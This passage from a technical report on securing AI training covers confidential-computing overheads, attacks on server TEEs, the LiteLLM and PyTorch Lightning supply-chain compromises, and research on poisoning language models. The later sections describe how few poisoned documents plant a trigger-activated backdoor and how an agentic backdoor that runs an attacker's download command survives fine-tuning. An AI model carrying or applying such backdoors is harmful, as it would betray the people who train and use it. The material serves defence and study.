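| 8 × H200 (Hopper) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters, full | Verma and Drean | 18% | 22% |
| 8 × H200 (Hopper) | Gemma 4, 31 billion, LoRA | Verma and Drean | 32% | 48% |
| 8 × B300 (Blackwell) | Llama 3.3, 70 billion, full | Verma and Drean | 21% | 27% |
| 8 × B300 (Blackwell) | Llama 3.3, 70 billion, LoRA | Verma and Drean | 30% | 42% |
| 8 × B200 (Blackwell) | In-house model, 41 billion, 16-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid | 12% | 13% |
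| 8 × B200 (Blackwell) | In-house model, 41 billion, 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid | 19% | 24% |
| 8 × B200 (Blackwell) | In-house mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion | Asad and Grunseid | 10% | 11% |

At Verma and Drean's rates, a full fine-tuning job that would otherwise take ten days would take a little over 12. Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, though they compared the same hardware with protection on and off. Verma and Drean ran each training setup only once with protection on and once with it off. Differences between the two teams' results may come as much from the models and software as from the chips.

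These figures are limited evidence about training on the scale of Apertus, which used 2,048 processors in 512 nodes. Traffic between servers would have to take the slow route through the main processors, which neither team measured. Protection also makes slow jobs harder to diagnose, because Nvidia disables detailed GPU profiling and some timers in confidential mode, as they could leak information.

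### What it costs in inference

The performance loss can be much smaller when running a finished model. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% for a 229-billion-parameter model on eight B200 GPUs, and 1.5% on four. Nvidia reported losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter model on its B300 platform. On a single Hopper H200, Verma and Drean found a loss of 1% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 8% for one with 8 billion.

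These results depend on suitable software. An 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 lost 34% to 39% of its throughput with a standard program for serving models. After each token, the GPU had to wait while the main processor collected the result through the bounce buffer. Moving that wait to a separate thread removed nearly all of the loss in a test with a larger model. Training has no equally simple fix, so a vendor's figure for inference is a poor guide to how much a training run will slow down. Reinforcement learning would incur both kinds of overhead, because the model has to generate answers as well as learn from them.

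### Why communication dominates the cost

Arithmetic inside a GPU runs at almost full speed, because the data there is unencrypted. The slowdown comes from data and commands that cross between chips. If communication takes up a share s of each training step, and protection makes it slower by a fraction c, the step becomes longer by about

extra time = s × c

For example, if communication takes 30% of a step and becomes 40% slower, the step takes 12% longer. This explains two patterns in the table. LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same coordination, so s is larger. Using 8-bit numbers speeds up the arithmetic but not the exchanges between GPUs, so s is larger there too.

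Training needs a lot of communication because the GPUs must combine their results. In one common arrangement, each of n GPUs processes different examples, and then all of them add up their gradients. They pass pieces around a ring in n − 1 steps to form the sums, then take another n − 1 steps to distribute them. Each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another at every step, which makes 4(n − 1) operations for each exchange. With k exchanges per training step, the total is

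4 × k × (n − 1)

Lee and colleagues counted 5 exchanges per training step for ResNet-50, a small image model, and 142 for the language model GPT-2 XL. With four GPUs, each GPU performs 60 operations for ResNet-50 and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL.

They also reported that protection made GPT-2 XL training 41.6 times slower on four GPUs. However, Nvidia had not released the drivers needed for protected training on several GPUs, so they emulated the encryption with their own programs. Later measurements on real hardware show far smaller slowdowns. The emulation is more useful for showing that fewer, larger exchanges help. Combining the gradients into bigger batches reduced the slowdown to about threefold.

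It is unclear how much of the slowdown in training comes from encryption itself. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypted communication, but they tested only Blackwell. Verma and Drean found that each small exchange between GPUs took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper, which does not encrypt those links. This suggests that much of the delay comes from setting up each exchange. Blackwell also loses time because its untrusted switch can no longer add up the GPUs' results.

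### Attacks on server TEEs since 2025

In late 2025, two groups published WireTap and Battering RAM, attacks on SGX that use a device placed between a memory module and the server's motherboard. Both worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended this approach to the newer DDR5 memory. An attacker needs physical access, control of the server's operating system and equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

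TEE.fail broke both confidentiality and attestation. Intel's memory encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address, which let Chuang and colleagues work out an attestation key. With that key they could sign false attestations for machines that had no protection. They could also present another computer's GPU attestation as their own. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

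*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on memory integrity. A device drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as though it were current. Encryption doesn't reveal this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. The attack affects Intel and AMD servers, and on Intel's TDX it can also produce forged attestations.

Intel and AMD both replied to TEE.fail that their products do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel kept its existing position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Intel did update its lists of revoked certificates to limit the use of false statements from a bot that the researchers had built, but it warned that the checking tool supplied with the bot used an old list and would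 still accept the false statements. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it could not fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

Other recent attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can read and change the memory of AMD confidential virtual machines and forge their attestations. *SKYFALL* shows that privileged software can recover data from such machines through traces left in the processor's cache. Chip makers can often correct such flaws with updates, and a customer can then require an attestation that shows the new version. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An attacker with that secret can make an unsafe machine appear up to date.

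### Is a TEE worth having if the operator can open the server?

Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that these products are supposed to address, but the chip makers promise less. Rezabek and colleagues explain that memory encryption is meant to defeat someone who removes the memory and studies it elsewhere, but that Intel and AMD exclude tampering with the memory connections of a running server. A cloud company can do that to its own servers, so the chip makers do not promise the hospital full protection from the company it wanted to guard against.

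A stolen attestation key makes the problem worse, because the attacker can use it far from the server it came from. With the key from one compromised processor, a dishonest operator could run the hospital's job on an ordinary machine and still pass the check. The hospital can reduce this risk by accepting only processors that it knows are in secure buildings.

Rezabek and colleagues propose checking the location by tying the TDX statement to a second one from a separate security chip, with a certificate issued by the cloud company. Together, they are meant to prove that the job is running in that company's data centre. The hospital must then trust the company not to tamper with its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the company would lose more from damage to its reputation than it could gain from an attack. This is plausible for a large public cloud, but less so for a small operator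 or one acting under a government order. A bribed technician would not share the company's incentives either.

A TEE is therefore still worth having when the hospital trusts the company's buildings but not all of its software and administrators. On an ordinary server, an administrator can copy the records from memory remotely with standard tools. With a TEE, they need either an unpatched flaw or a device inside the server. A TEE is not enough against an operator who is willing and has time to open the machine. A hospital facing that threat should train on its own hardware or use a method that never gives the operator readable data, such as computing on encrypted data.

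### When the TEE works and privacy still fails

Even a flawless trusted execution environment (TEE) does not stop a trained model from revealing its training data. Suppose a hospital checks the TEE's attestation, trains its model, decrypts the weights and gives its doctors access. A doctor could later type the first line of a discharge letter, and the model could complete it with the name and diagnosis of a real patient from the training data.

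The TEE hid the records from the cloud company during training, as intended. The patient's record reached the doctor through the finished model, which the hospital had deliberately taken out of the protected area. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and encrypting memory during training does not change what the model learns. The attestation would have been the same whether or not the model had memorised the record.

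If the TEE's protection were broken, the operator could copy every record, even if the finished model revealed nothing about any patient. To limit what the model itself reveals, the hospital has to change the training method.

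## Checking the code and its suppliers

A trusted execution environment protects any software the hospital loads into it, including malicious code that steals data. If a library in the virtual machine image is malicious, the attestation still matches, because the hospital computed the expected hashes from the same image. The hospital therefore needs other grounds for trusting its code, most of which was written by other people. A single command can install a package from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software, along with dozens of others it depends on.

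### Four claims about a file

A developer can check several things about a downloaded file, and they are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What may still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This file is unchanged | Its hash matches the hash of a known copy | The known copy was malicious |
| This party published it | A valid digital signature | Someone stole the party's key or took over its account |
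| This source code produced it | A signed record of the build, called *build provenance* | The source code is malicious or has a flaw |
| It is safe to run | None of the above | – |

Judging whether code is safe requires examining what it does. People can read it, scan it for known malware, or run it in a sandbox and log what it tries to contact, but all of these methods miss things. Hashes, signatures and build records instead narrow down who could have inserted malicious code, and at what point.

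### Pinning and lockfiles

*Pinning* a package means naming the exact version to install. LiteLLM, for example, is a popular library for calling over a hundred language-model services through one interface. A project that asks for "litellm>=1.80" gets the newest version available, whoever uploaded it. A stricter request names one version and its hash:

litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:164a3ef3e19f309e…

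The full hash has 64 characters, and this one comes from the list of checked releases in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The installer downloads the file, computes its hash and stops if the two hashes differ. This protects against anyone who alters the file on PyPI or during download, as long as the developer took the original hash from a good copy.

A *lockfile* records a version and a hash for every package in a project, including the dependencies of dependencies. PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in March 2026 warns that the common command "pip freeze" does not produce a lockfile, because it records versions without hashes. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time did not pin a version and so fetched the latest one.

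Lockfiles protect only the builds that use them. *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by FutureSearch, an AI research company hit by the March attack, counted 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM. Of these, 2,054 (88%) allowed the malicious versions. Even if the developers of these packages used lockfiles for their own work, anyone who installed one of the packages afresh could still get the malware.

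Pinning to a tag is weaker than pinning to a hash. In Git, which most projects use to track source code, a hash identifies each commit, or saved state of the code. A tag such as "v1.2" is a name that the repository's owner can move from one commit to another. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how, on 19 March 2026, attackers pointed existing tags of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, at a malicious release. Projects that had pinned those tags then ran the malicious release.

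### Recording how a build was made

The files on PyPI are usually the output of a build, in which an automated service packages or compiles the source code. Build provenance links the output to the source. A common format for this provenance is the *in-toto statement*, which has a subject (the name and hash of a file) and a predicate (the claims about it). The build service signs the whole statement.

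One such record covers release 1.9.0 of torchmetrics, a library for measuring model performance. Costa explains in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* that the record ties the file to one commit in the project's repository and to the workflow, or automated script, that published it. A user can check the signature, compare the recorded hash with that of the downloaded file, and confirm that the repository and workflow are the expected ones.

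The torchmetrics record uses *Sigstore*, a free signing service designed so that projects need not keep a long-lived private key:

1. The build job proves its identity to Sigstore with a token from the platform it runs on, such as GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires after about ten minutes.
3. The job signs the file or statement and discards the key.
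4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log, where the project can look for releases it did not make.

This leaves no signing key to steal later. The user has to trust the platform to identify jobs correctly and Sigstore to issue certificates properly. An attacker who controls the workflow will get a valid signature.

*SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a scale for how far to trust a build record. Its build levels are cumulative.

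| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build 1 | A record of how the build happened | Against mistakes |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Against changes after the build |
| Build 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Against changes during the build |

Even at Build 3, the user has to trust the build service. A *reproducible build* reduces the need for that trust. Anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so independent parties can each build it and compare hashes. Developers first have to remove every source of variation, including timestamps and file order. After the March attack, LiteLLM's staff made a looser check by comparing the contents of each release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the matching commit.

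Schneier (2026), in *Python Supply-Chain Compromise*, counted SLSA and Sigstore among the "really boring things" needed to secure these libraries. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, observe that such tools largely do not cover where a machine-learning model's data came from or how the model changed over time. They propose adding claims about data, settings and hardware to in-toto statements, so that each claim applies to one exact set of weights.

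### Signing a model

A large model is usually a folder of many files, including the weights, settings and vocabulary. Signing each file separately would let an attacker combine validly signed files from different versions. Model-signing tools, such as the one from the Open Source Security Foundation, therefore hash every file, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest. At 1 gigabyte per second, hashing the 132-gigabyte Apertus checkpoint would take a little over two minutes, which is negligible compared with the training time.

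The signature shows that the files are the ones the signer released. It will still be valid if poisoned data gave the model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) before the developer signed it. Tan and colleagues make the same point about integrity checks in general.

### Checkpoints that run code

Some checkpoint formats can contain instructions as well as numbers. For years, PyTorch, the most common library for training neural networks, saved checkpoints in Python's *pickle* format. A pickle file is a small program for rebuilding Python objects. It can name a function, supply its arguments and have Python call it. Checkpoints normally use this to rebuild tables of numbers, but a malicious file can call a function that runs system commands. The attack happens as soon as someone loads the file, before the model runs.

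Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default allowed only a short list of functions when it loads a checkpoint. This is much safer, but the loader still interprets instructions from a file that may be untrustworthy. In 2025, researchers found that files could run code even in the restricted mode of earlier versions.

The *safetensors* format has no instructions to interpret. A file has three parts:

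- 8 bytes that give the length of the header
- a text header that lists each table's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file
- the numbers themselves

The loader reads the header, checks that the positions are valid and copies the numbers into memory. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes. The format holds only tables and short text notes, so a team that needs to save other Python objects with a checkpoint must store them in another way.

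Safetensors doesn't cover the other files in a model's folder, which may include Python code that runs if the user allows it. Tan and colleagues suggest an automatic gate that admits, quarantines or blocks each model before it reaches a trusted environment. The gate would reject unsafe formats, scan any embedded code and quarantine models that lack good evidence of their origin. They have a plan for evaluating this design but no results yet.

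### LiteLLM, March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with the compromise of Trivy, which LiteLLM's automated build ran to look for security flaws. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the build installed the newest version of Trivy every time, without pinning a version or checking its hash. One of these runs installed the malicious release.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, acknowledge two further causes in *Security Townhall Updates*: all the steps of LiteLLM's build shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The scanner needed none of those passwords but could read them all. The attackers used a stolen one to upload versions 1.82.7 (10:39 UTC) and 1.82.8 (10:52 UTC) straight to PyPI on 24 March. The malicious code never appeared in LiteLLM's public repository, so nobody reviewing the source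 would have seen it.

Version 1.82.7 ran its malware when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware ran even if nobody used LiteLLM. Both collected cloud keys, the SSH keys that staff use to log in to other machines, database passwords and settings files. According to the advisory in Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), the malware also installed itself as a fake "System Telemetry Service", which contacted the attackers for further instructions. On a machine with access to a training cluster, the stolen keys could also give the attackers the cluster's data and checkpoints.

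The attackers were exposed by their own mistake, which was that each time the malware started Python, the new copy started the malware again. At FutureSearch, a code editor's plugin had installed LiteLLM as a dependency, and an engineer's laptop froze with about 11,000 processes running. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces the engineer's investigation with the AI model Claude. Claude at first attributed the problem to a runaway loop in its own tools. It identified the malware at 11:40, and the engineer emailed PyPI at 11:58.

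Published accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available.

| Source | Quarantine time (UTC) | Time since first upload |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM | About 11:19 | About 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch's later analysis | 11:25 | 46 minutes |
| PyPI | About 13:11 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| NHS England | 13:38 | 2 hours 59 minutes |

PyPI's figure is the best supported. The two shortest times cannot be right, because FutureSearch's own log records the engineer downloading a fresh malicious copy at 11:58. PyPI puts the first report at the same time, 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI also carried out the quarantine, so it is a better authority on the end time than NHS England's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to health organisations. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, but at the usual rate of about 1,700 LiteLLM installations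 a minute, there would have been only 68,000 installations of any version in 40 minutes.

The attackers also tried to suppress the warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion on GitHub, which hosts the code, and that the owner's account closed it as "not planned". Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image pinned its dependencies.

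### PyTorch Lightning, April 2026

PyTorch Lightning organises the training loop, so it normally runs inside the job that reads the data and writes the weights. Its main package, "lightning", had about 311,000 downloads a day, according to the security company Snyk. On 30 April 2026, an attacker uploaded versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of the package.

Costa, who works for the security company Safety, found that the uploads had bypassed the project's usual release process. GitHub had no matching release or build. The uploading computer used Python 3.14.3, whereas the one used for the previous release had Python 3.9.25. The usual process publishes three packages within seconds of each other, but this time only "lightning" received new versions. The attacker evidently had a valid publishing credential, perhaps one limited to that package, but it is unclear how they obtained it. Lightning AI, the company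 behind the library, still listed the root cause as under investigation when it last updated its advisory on 12 May.

Signed build provenance could have exposed the fake releases, but the project's genuine releases didn't have it either, so users couldn't identify a fake by its missing build record. The same company's torchmetrics did have such records.

The attacker inserted 19 lines near the top of the file that Python reads when a program loads the library. They started a hidden background task that downloaded a program for running JavaScript and used it to run 11 megabytes of disguised code. The code looked for GitHub tokens, cloud keys and package-publishing credentials. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*, reports that it also looked for passwords stored in browsers, and quotes Microsoft as saying it had seen activity on only "a small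 number of devices".

The exposure time is less certain than for LiteLLM. Endor Labs (2026) start their timeline at 12:45 UTC, and Costa reports that PyPI quarantined the versions "within hours". Lightning AI's advisory, reproduced in full in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), gives neither an upload nor a removal time. OSV, a public database of software flaws, also files the advisory under the older package name "pytorch-lightning", which did not receive the malicious versions, so a scanner that relied on this entry alone could look for the wrong package.

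Accounts of the discovery also give little detail. Someone flagged the versions on PyPI, and within minutes a member of the community described the hidden code on GitHub. When an outside researcher posted a follow-up, a project account closed it after about a minute and replied with a meme reading "SILENCE DEVELOPER". Costa thinks the attacker probably controlled that account or a maintainer's session. In both incidents, then, users could not rely on the project's own page for a warning.

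### A malicious release with a valid signature

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It isolated the build steps, signed its container images and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which gives the release workflow a short-lived credential for each upload. LiteLLM acknowledges that on 21 October 2026 this new pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that staff accidentally published in a file in May. They removed the file but never cancelled the key. In October the attacker used it to enter an experimental system and found a GitHub token with owner permissions for the organisation. The attacker then used this token to steal the tokens of two engineers, switch off the protections on the release repository and point it at their own code.

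A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start a release and another's to approve it. The attacker's release stayed on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), and on the container registry until 14:20.

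A user who checked the signature would have found it valid. Build provenance would have helped only if it recorded the repository the code came from, not just the workflow that packaged it. LiteLLM has since switched to signing without a stored key, which makes keys harder to steal but would not have stopped someone who controlled the pipeline.

### The ByteDance intern

An insider may do harm without stealing anything. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with model training. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that, according to ByteDance, this had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

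ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), Mo and Goh reported for Reuters, citing the state-owned *Legal Weekly*. The company accused the intern of sabotaging the team's training tasks by manipulating code and making unauthorised modifications. A Beijing court accepted the case, according to the *South China Morning Post*. An internal company notice attributed the alleged sabotage to dissatisfaction with how the team shared out resources. The intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigations, so these remain one side's allegations.

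The most dramatic details were rumours on Chinese social media. Posts described a virus, more than 8,000 graphics processors and losses of $10 million or more, and claimed that the intern had sat through meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. ByteDance called the figures for processors and losses "seriously exaggerated".

If the allegations are true, signatures would have done little, because an insider can sign a harmful change with their own valid key. The damage may also look accidental. A line of code that occasionally raises the learning rate would make a model worse, and the Apertus team accidentally did much the same to its smaller model.

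Requiring a second person to approve every change to shared training code is more useful, because a saboteur then has to get the harmful line past a colleague. The system that launches jobs should accept only approved commits and compare hashes before starting a job, so that nobody can edit the code between review and use. Colleagues still miss subtle changes, and review fails if one person controls two accounts, as LiteLLM's attacker did.

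Narrow permissions limit the remaining risk. An intern usually needs to run their own experiments and read shared code, but not to change a colleague's job or checkpoints. If the team logs who changed each file and which commit each run used, it can match a run that went wrong with the change that preceded it. The people whose actions are logged must not be able to edit the logs.

### What each control would have done

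The table assumes the control was working before the attack. "Stopped" means the malicious code would not have run, "limited" means less damage or quicker discovery, and "missed" means the control would have had no real effect.

| Control | LiteLLM, March | PyTorch Lightning | ByteDance (as alleged) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lockfile with hashes | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |
| Three-day wait before installing new releases | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |
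| Valid signature from any project member | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Build provenance from the usual workflow | Stopped, if the project had published it | Stopped, if the project had published it | Missed |
| Safetensors for checkpoints | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Egress denied by default | Limited | Limited | Missed |
| Review of source code changes | Missed | Missed | Probably stopped |
| Narrow permissions | Limited | Limited | Stopped or limited |
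| Protected logs | Limited | Limited | Limited |

Blocking unapproved outbound connections would have worked better against the LiteLLM malware than against the Lightning malware. The LiteLLM malware sent stolen data to an address that no training cluster would have approved. The Lightning malware fetched part of itself from GitHub and could also send stolen data there, and many developers allow connections to GitHub.

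Narrow permissions could also have stopped the LiteLLM attack one step earlier. If the company had kept its publishing passwords away from the Trivy scanner, the attackers could not have used the compromised scanner to publish anything on PyPI.

### What pinning costs

Pinning a package to a fixed version blocks security fixes as well as malicious releases. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier. It later disclosed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in its proxy server's access-key check that let attackers insert database commands. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a team that followed the advice by pinning 1.82.6 avoided the malware but ran a vulnerable server.

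PyPI recommends a compromise called a *dependency cooldown*, in which the installer ignores any release younger than, say, three days. PyPI removed both malicious LiteLLM uploads within three hours, so even a one-day cooldown would have blocked them. Each extra day catches only malware that has gone unnoticed for longer, and it also delays fixes for known flaws. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, therefore skip the wait for security fixes by default. A team that pins everything needs a similar exception, plus a scanner that reports when a pinned version has a known flaw.

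Cooldowns also depend on other users installing new releases first. FutureSearch found the March malware because one of its machines had installed it. If every user waited three days, discovery would depend on researchers who scan new uploads, and PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, plus updates to existing ones.

Delays in installing security fixes may become riskier. LiteLLM now releases fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry first, because attackers can use AI tools to work out from a public fix how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

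### If the algorithms fail

All of these checks assume that nobody can forge a signature or produce two files with the same hash. Whether that is true depends on the algorithms used, and some older algorithms have failed.

The two companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which governments and companies are adopting because future quantum computers could break older methods. *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the findings are new and valid and concern algorithms now in use. According to the *Financial Times*, they do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard. The public does not know whether the findings affect the algorithms that Sigstore and model-signing tools use, or how much computing power an attack would take.

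A weak signature algorithm could let an attacker sign malware in a supplier's name without stealing a key, though a lockfile would still reject a file with the wrong hash. A weak hash function could be worse, because signatures, lockfiles and build records all rely on hashes. An attacker who could construct a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash could get the harmless file approved, then replace it with the malicious one.

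Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that are common today. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist such machines. The new signatures are larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the standards, produces 2,420-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for a common current type, but the difference is negligible for a 132-gigabyte checkpoint. Finding and updating every tool that checks signatures, and re-signing the old releases that people still use, is harder.

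## Checking the data: unaltered is not the same as harmless

A developer who has checked a dataset's signature and compared its hash might conclude that the data is safe to train on. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The signature is valid, so the publisher signed this hash.
2. The downloaded files have the same hash, so they are the files that the publisher hashed.
3. The files were harmless when the publisher hashed them.

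Software can confirm that the signature is valid and the hashes match, but these checks can't show that the files were harmless. If someone planted bad examples before the publisher computed the hash, the hash check only confirms that they arrived unaltered. Model signing has the same limit.

Data poisoning can give a model a general bias or a backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be an odd string of characters, an ordinary phrase or a topic. Hashes help only against poison added after the data was hashed.

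### Web addresses that change after indexing

Publishing an image dataset as a list of web addresses avoids storage costs and possible copyright and privacy problems. But each developer then has to download the images, perhaps years after the publisher compiled the list. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) how an attacker could exploit this delay. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can take over the lease and serve any image at the addresses still on the list.

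The table gives some of their measurements. The last column is a minimum.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |

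For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already expired when it was released.

Changing a much smaller share of the data was enough to affect a model. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the data, and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of tests. The researchers also looked for signs of such an attack on two of the datasets and found none.

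Hashes work well here. The publisher hashes each image when first collecting it and lists the hash beside the image's address. The download program then discards any image whose hash does not match. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the datasets published such hashes.

Hash checks also reject harmless changes, and websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched copies from 2018. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online. A *perceptual hash*, which changes little when a picture still looks similar, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

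### Edits made just before a snapshot

Training data can be poisoned before it is hashed. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and its articles are copied in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before its turn. Even if editors undo the change within the hour, the published copy keeps it, and that copy will still match its hash.

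Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though limits on rapid editing would probably prevent an attack on that scale. They based the estimate on records of past edits and made none themselves.

The remedy is for Wikipedia to hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. This would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. An attacker could still choose neglected articles or make changes too subtle for an editor to notice.

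### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe how much data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For Apertus 1.0, that would have meant 15 billion tokens, which few attackers could place on the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

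They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The measure of success was *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model saw over 20 times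 as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the attack.

The same pattern held in two other tests. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter assistant to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

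These behaviours were simple, and producing gibberish is among the easiest to teach and measure. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

### Harmful actions and later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and whether it survived further training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned data trained the models to run a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The researchers then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer.

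The backdoor survived in the finished agents. When the trigger was a kind of file path that could appear in an ordinary request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The middle model did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. A rare string of characters used as the trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the command.

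This attack needed much more poisoned data than the gibberish one. Hu and colleagues generated about 500,000 documents to reach 0.1%. With 2,500 documents, which had about as many tokens as the 250 in the earlier experiment, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single run with the rare string. So 250 documents is not a general threshold for backdoors.

Later training weakens some kinds of poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over a competitor. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference by 19 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean data, 2.6 points remained. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, 7.4 points remained.

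Fine-tuning thus removed more of the effect in larger models, while the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted was stronger in larger models. This difference may be because ordinary fine-tuning data covers opinions and comparisons but almost never contains the trigger, so it does not train the model to unlearn the backdoor. Both sets of experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

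### Choosing sources

A developer can avoid some poison by not collecting text that strangers can easily change. Graf and colleagues estimated how much of a comment-posting campaign would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still had one passed the later filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

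0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker would need to try to comment on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments, so spam protection on real sites could make the attack harder.

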